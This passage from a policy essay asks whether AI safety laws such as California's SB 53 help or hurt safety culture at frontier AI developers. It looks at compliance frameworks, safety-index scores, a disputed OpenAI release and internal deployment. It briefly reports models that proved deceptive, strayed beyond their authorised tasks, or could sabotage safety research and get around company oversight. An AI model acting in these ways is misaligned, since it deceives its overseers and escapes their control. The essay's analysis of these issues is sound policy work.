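One event suggests the opposite. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra,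 in November.

This is roughly what Arnold hoped a careful company would do. Staff asked whether the new model was safe enough, the answer was no, and the company gave up a release despite competition from rivals. No regulator seems to have ordered it to, but OpenAI was under outside pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry that summer, and SB 53 could penalise the company for ignoring its own framework. We can't tell how much the company's culture contributed to the decision, but the decision does show that legal pressure had not stopped OpenAI's staff from finding and reporting a very unwelcome test result.

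### How companies have complied

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote that much of the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

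OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, when it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the European code. It acknowledged that the new framework overlaps with its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Its account of how it meets the European code begins with testing that it says it has done for years.

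So the companies mostly reorganised material they already had, which was partly by design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. Anthropic said something similar when it endorsed SB 53, noting that the bill would formalise what many developers already did. Such a law gives staff little to resent, but it also can't improve their work much unless their company would otherwise have let its safety practices slip.

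Anthropic argues that the law serves its purpose by stopping companies from quietly abandoning commitments as competition grows. But the law did not protect the pause pledge that Anthropic weakened, because that pledge was in the company's voluntary policy rather than the document it wrote for SB 53. Even a pledge in the SB 53 document could be weakened, because a company can change that document as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

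Zhu adds that neither California nor the European Union requires a company to list each change. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its compliance framework, covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so readers can't check whether the list is complete.

Some of the work looks new. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. OpenAI's legal framework has a section on models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The company admits it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess this risk. The institute thinks the new frameworks have "weak teeth",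 since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

SB 53 addresses safety culture most directly through its rules on whistleblowers and internal reporting channels, which Brookings calls "cultural governance". There are no public figures on how often staff use these channels. A good policy may not be enough to get people to speak up. The institute's graders thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company.

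### Ratings before and after SB 53

The Future of Life Institute's index is the nearest thing to a before-and-after measure. The table compares the scores in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), from before SB 53 became law, with those a year later.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
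| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Six of the seven companies improved, which we would not expect if SB 53 had badly damaged their safety practices. But the law probably didn't cause the improvement either. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which SB 53 probably doesn't cover, improved by an average of 0.18, the same as the American companies other than xAI. With xAI included, the American average is only 0.03.

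This comparison is very rough. It covers seven companies, and the institute changed some of its indicators during the year, for example by adding one on military uses of AI. The graders relied on public documents, press reports and a survey that only five companies answered in 2026. They could check whether a company had published a whistleblowing policy, but not whether its engineers would hesitate to skip a test.

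The European duties also cover American companies that offer their models in Europe, so Mistral isn't under much stricter rules than they are. Its last place is therefore weak evidence that strict European rules do little for safety. Mistral also told Axios that the index penalises companies that release models openly and let customers add their own safeguards.

### The first alleged breach of SB 53

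In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

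OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and it judged that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

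The dispute shows a problem with letting companies write their own rules. OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But before 2026, an outsider who noticed the same gap could only have complained about a broken promise. SB 53 gave OpenAI a reason to explain publicly how it reached its decision.

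Three months later, OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets its duty under SB 53. This may make it harder for California to enforce promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, although the law's ban on misleading statements might still cover some of them. There is no evidence that OpenAI separated the documents because of the dispute. But any company that keeps its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document faces less legal risk if it breaks them.

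### Models that never leave the company

Before releasing their most capable models, developers use them internally to write code and help with research. These models often have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than the public versions. In April 2025, before any of the state laws passed, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of this internal use "appears absent".

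SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly fill the gap by requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state regular summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies several remaining problems. Companies have to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. The state receives summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to verify them. The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to report.

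Kwon and Casper describe how this could go wrong. A company assesses an internal model in January, then trains it a little more every day and connects it to new tools. Each change seems too small to report. By March the model may be far more capable than the one the company assessed, and the next summary gives the state only a snapshot of it. European rules have a similar gap because the most detailed reports are due only when a company puts a model on the market.

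OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate models before using them widely inside the company, instead of afterwards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards they have and who is in charge of them.

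Safety culture matters most for work on internal models, because hardly anyone outside the company can check it. If Arnold is right about backlash, staff who resent the rules for public releases could become careless with internal models without any regulator noticing. But with so little outside checking, a company can also neglect these models even if its staff don't resent the rules.

### What staff think of regulation

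Arnold's argument depends on how the people doing the work see a rule, and there is little evidence about this at frontier developers. The clearest evidence is the employees' letter supporting SB 1047. The signatories wrote that testing powerful models for severe harms was feasible and appropriate for their companies, so they did not regard the bill's main requirement as senseless. But they were self-selected, and nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of employees.

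Interviews with people who work on responsible AI suggest that outside pressure can help them, though they mostly work on problems such as bias rather than catastrophes. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations and found that organisations commonly acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or regulation. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues found that employees struggled to get ethical problems taken seriously in companies focused on launching products, and that those who raised concerns took a personal risk.

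A legal duty could reduce that risk, because an employee who points to the law doesn't have to persuade her manager that the problem matters. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners and concluded that a formal internal checklist could similarly strengthen individuals who had been pushing for fairness on their own. They also warned that people may misuse checklists that don't fit their needs.

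These studies support the idea that rules and committed staff can make each other more effective, as they seem to have done for American privacy officers. They can't show that managers become more careful, because the researchers mostly heard from people who wanted their companies to do more. An engineer who only wants to ship her product might describe the same rule as a nuisance. There seems to be no published interview study on whether the teams that test frontier models for catastrophic risks use SB 53 in arguments with their managers.

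### Whether compliance takes effort away from safety

Regulation could also weaken safety by using up time, even if everyone accepts it. The best-known estimate of the burden comes from an argument about whether safety rules would make the United States lose an AI race with China. The blogger Scott Alexander made it in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He reasoned as follows:

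1. Two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year.
2. A company that did the same work itself might spend $25 million, because it pays higher salaries.
3. The next generation of models might cost $25 billion or more to train, so testing would add about 0.1%.
4. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%.
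5. Later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1%.

Alexander concluded that a country able to train a model ten times bigger than its rival's would still train one about 9.8 times bigger. The estimate is informal, and its most important step, the factor of ten, comes from conversations with an unstated number of people.

Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025) that a company can't separate compliance from the rest of its work so neatly. His example was Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. In his view, the department slows the business by far more than that because other people have to wait for it. He also thought the burden of compliance builds up through a company's culture and hiring, and wondered whether brilliant 22-year-olds would want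 to join a company with more compliance work.

Krishnan is probably right that waiting hurts companies more than paying salaries does. But Alexander's factor of ten was already meant to cover delay, and Krishnan has no measurement of how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down. He also accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. On hiring, one reader of his essay replied that the strong researchers he knew wanted people to build AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. He was describing only people he knew, but his reply suggests that strict safety work can attract talented people as well as put them off.

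For safety culture, the right measure is how much of the compliance work falls on people who would otherwise be looking for dangers, and neither writer measures that. A delay can make a company less competitive without making it less careful, and Arnold would have welcomed slower development across the industry. But a burden that is trivial for the company could be very heavy for its safety team. Suppose a company spends $25 billion on training and $500 million on safety staff. If compliance is funded from the safety budget, Alexander's direct cost of $25 million would take 5% of that budget, and his full 1% of training spending, or $250 million, would take half.

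The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, published on LessWrong, imagines how regulation might weaken safety culture inside a company. Alice works on the company's safety team and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests missed. But the regulator won't approve the model because it is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Everyone involved knows that the regulations are out of date. Alice's manager threatens to fire her if she works on anything other than the face recognition problem.

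Everyone in the story still cares about safety, but Alice no longer has time to investigate the danger. In the earlier calculation, the required hours replace voluntary hours that were worth more. The essay uses its stories to illustrate patterns and gives no cases from AI companies, though it compares the stories to the ethics boards that review research on human subjects.

The story assumes that Alice's company doesn't hire anyone else to satisfy the regulator, and that the regulator chooses the tests. A rich company can hire separate compliance staff, although people who understand dangerous models are scarce. The second assumption largely doesn't hold under SB 53, which lets companies choose their own tests, so an engineer in Alice's position is more likely to lose time to writing summaries than to fixing faces.

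European rules fit a little better with the claim that regulation diverts safety staff from more useful work. The code leads companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but OpenAI thinks that monitoring how people use a model after release often protects people better than testing it beforehand. If OpenAI is right, the staff who design those tests could be spending their time better. However, the company describes its work on this risk as exploratory, and there is no sign that it has taken many staff away from work on other dangers.

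Companies could replace most of this speculation with data. They know how many hours their safety teams spend on compliance, and they could ask staff how they would otherwise have used that time. No frontier developer seems to have published the hours or the staff's answers.
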